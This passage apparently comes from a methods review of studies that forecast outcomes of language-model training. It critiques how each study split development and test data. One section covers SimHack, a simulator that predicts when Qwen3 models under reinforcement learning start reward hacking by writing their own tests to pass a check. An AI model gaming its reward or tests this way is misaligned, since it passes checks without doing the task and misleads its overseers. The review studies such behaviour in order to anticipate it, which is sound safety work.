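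They disclose one overlap between development and test data. They measured the effect of six harmless datasets to decide how large a change counts as a failure, and one of these was also a test dataset. The overlap had no practical effect. Leaving that dataset out of the calculation changed 8 of the 426 labels and moved the AUC from 0.797 to 0.799, using a version of the forecaster fitted without the validation data. They also used part of the test set to check how many sample rows to show the language models, and the number they use, 100, scored best. If this inflated any scores, it was those of the competing forecasters.

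The choice of a logistic regression shows why the validation split matters. The validation triples had new datasets but old models, and on them more flexible methods reached an AUC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the logistic regression. Chen and colleagues realised that this split did not match their claim about new models. They instead left out one training model at a time, and the logistic regression did slightly better. On the test set it scored 0.79, while the flexible methods scored 0.74 to 0.77.

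### The onset of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that pass a check. If the check has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts when reward hacking begins, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers are hacks. The model in this study solves programming problems, and the loophole lets it write its own tests.

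SimHack is a simulator that never runs the language model's training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack or something else. Write Sₜ for these probabilities at step t and Bₜ for the outcomes of the answers sampled at that step. The simulator updates the probabilities by

Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ)

where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the β term adds new ones. Both can carry the effect of a rewarded hack on one problem over to other problems. (The software applies an update of this form to log-odds and smooths it over steps.) Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onset times.

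Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of one configuration of Qwen3-0.6B and tested it on eight configurations of Qwen3-4B, with 10 runs each. They split the data by configuration, which includes the model. The simulator's forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. The simulator receives answers that Qwen3-4B gave before reinforcement learning, which is legitimate because a team could collect them before starting the run.

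| Part of the set-up | Reference runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B in all eight configurations |
| Problems, loophole, reward and detector of hacks | One set | The same set |
| Training algorithm | GRPO with LoRA | The same |
| Order of problems | One random order | Same order in one configuration, different in seven |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Same in seven configurations, 3 × 10⁻⁵ in one |
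| Answers sampled per problem | 16 | Same in six configurations, 32 or 64 in two |

One test configuration thus differs from the reference runs only in model size. Its error was 13.8%, slightly above the average, so the shared settings don't seem to have inflated the measured accuracy. The shared problems limit the claim more, because SimHack learns separate parameters for each problem and cannot forecast a run on problems absent from the reference runs. Deng and colleagues fitted a new simulator for a second loophole. The results therefore support using SimHack to choose between configurations in a familiar environment before paying for runs of a larger model. All eight test configurations also start from the same model, so the result on model size is a single case.

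The average error includes an error of zero for the configuration with the lower learning rate. When a run never reaches the onset, Deng and colleagues record the last step of training, and the real and simulated medians for this configuration were probably both that step. The forecast correctly predicted that hacking would not take over before training ended, but it did not predict precisely when it would. Without this configuration, the average error is 12.9%.

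For comparison, they used five real runs of each configuration to predict the median onset of the other five, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. SimHack's advantage is smaller than it looks because the baseline's error includes chance variation from both groups of five runs, while a perfect forecast's error would include only the second group's. If the variation is normally distributed, a perfect forecast would have about 1/√2, or 71%, of the baseline's error. SimHack's error was 48% of the baseline's, so it probably had some luck on these eight configurations. They do not explain how they chose design settings such as the size of the learned parameters, so readers can't tell whether any test runs influenced those choices.

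Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to pick four problem orders that they had designed by hand to delay hacking. When they trained with these orders, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. This is a useful test because the forecasts came before the runs. But they did not report training with any hand-made orders that the simulator had ranked poorly, so the delay could be due partly or wholly to how they designed the orders rather than to the simulator's forecasts.

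### The arrival of a new capability

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicts when a small language model will learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". A component called the previous-token head usually forms first and gives each position information about the token before it. Howe forecasts that induction will appear about 975 steps after this component's score reaches 0.10.

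Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in the seed. The time when the component formed had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the time when the ability appeared. A rule based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, had the same correlation but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. Howe used 15 seeds to set the width of a prediction interval, which ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and contained the outcome for all of the other 15. Howe split the runs by seed, so this result applies to repeating a known configuration. The interval's centre, 975 steps, is also the median for all 30 runs, so the test seeds may have influenced it slightly.

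Howe avoided this problem in two blind tests by freezing the rule in a public record, then training new models and scoring the forecasts once. The first test used wider models and less repetitive text. All 10 intervals contained the outcome, and the preregistered pass mark was 7. The second test used a different artificial language, and 9 of 10 intervals contained the outcome. With only 10 forecasts, even a perfect score gives a 95% lower bound of about 74% on the true coverage.

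To measure false alarms, Howe built runs in which induction could not appear. Ten used text without repetition, five used one-layer models, and three more accompanied the first blind test. None of these 18 runs triggered an alarm, which puts an upper bound of 15% on the false-alarm rate if the runs are independent. But most were easy cases, since the previous-token head never formed in the ten runs without repetition, although Howe had predicted that it would.

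Howe then designed a language in which this component is useful even without induction. As Howe had predicted, the original rule raised a false alarm on all 10 blocked runs. A stricter rule, which also requires early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour, raised none on the same runs. Howe had fixed this rule in advance, although two earlier, failed designs of the language influenced the final one. The difference between 0 of 18 and 10 of 10 false alarms shows how strongly a false-alarm rate depends on the choice of negative cases.

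The fixed delay of 975 steps later failed because halving the learning rate or the batch size made the delay about 2.3 times as long. Both blind tests had left these settings unchanged, so they could not have exposed the problem. Howe replaced the rule with a proportional one, in which the ability arrives at about 1.19 times the alarm step. In a third blind test, with a new learning rate, all five outcomes fell within the forecast range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. This range is easier to hit than the original interval because it is wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, it covers 1,375 steps, compared with 300 for the original.

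Other failures came from 466 runs on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. A monitor based on the size of the weights worked on ordinary runs but gave no warning when an intervention held the weights steady. Another predictor appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a preregistered test because it had mostly detected the intervention. Thresholds fitted to one type of task did not work on another. Howe reports these failures under the same rules as the successes, which makes the successes more credible.

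Howe also examined public checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2, three families of larger language models. The component formed before the ability in all three. But these families have only one run for each configuration, so they cannot show whether the method predicts differences between seeds. All five Pythia models also acquired the ability at about the same point in training.

### What was new at test time

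The unit counts below refer to the level of the claim, and the units within a row are not always fully independent.

| Study and test | New at test time | Shared with development | Test units | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues, main test | Fine-tuning dataset | Base models, training method, similar bad advice | 3 datasets (36 runs) | Detecting misalignment in a calibrated base model on new data |
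| Nghiem and colleagues, larger models | Base model and dataset | Training method, seven traits | 2 base models | Transfer is possible but unreliable |
| Chen and colleagues | Target model and dataset | Failure modes, relatives of several test models | 5 models, 9 datasets (27 pairs) | Judging the risk of new data for known failures |
| Deng and colleagues | Model size, with changes to order, learning rate or number of answers | Problems, loophole, training algorithm | 8 configurations of 1 model (80 runs) | Comparing configurations in a familiar environment |
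| Howe, interval test | Seed | Entire configuration | 15 runs | Timing a known ability in a repeated configuration |
| Howe, first two blind tests | Model width and amount of repetition, or the language | Learning rate, batch size, type of model | 2 configurations (20 runs) | The same, after changes that leave the delay intact |
| Howe, third blind test | Learning rate | Ability, type of model | 1 configuration (5 runs) | Rough timing at a new learning rate |
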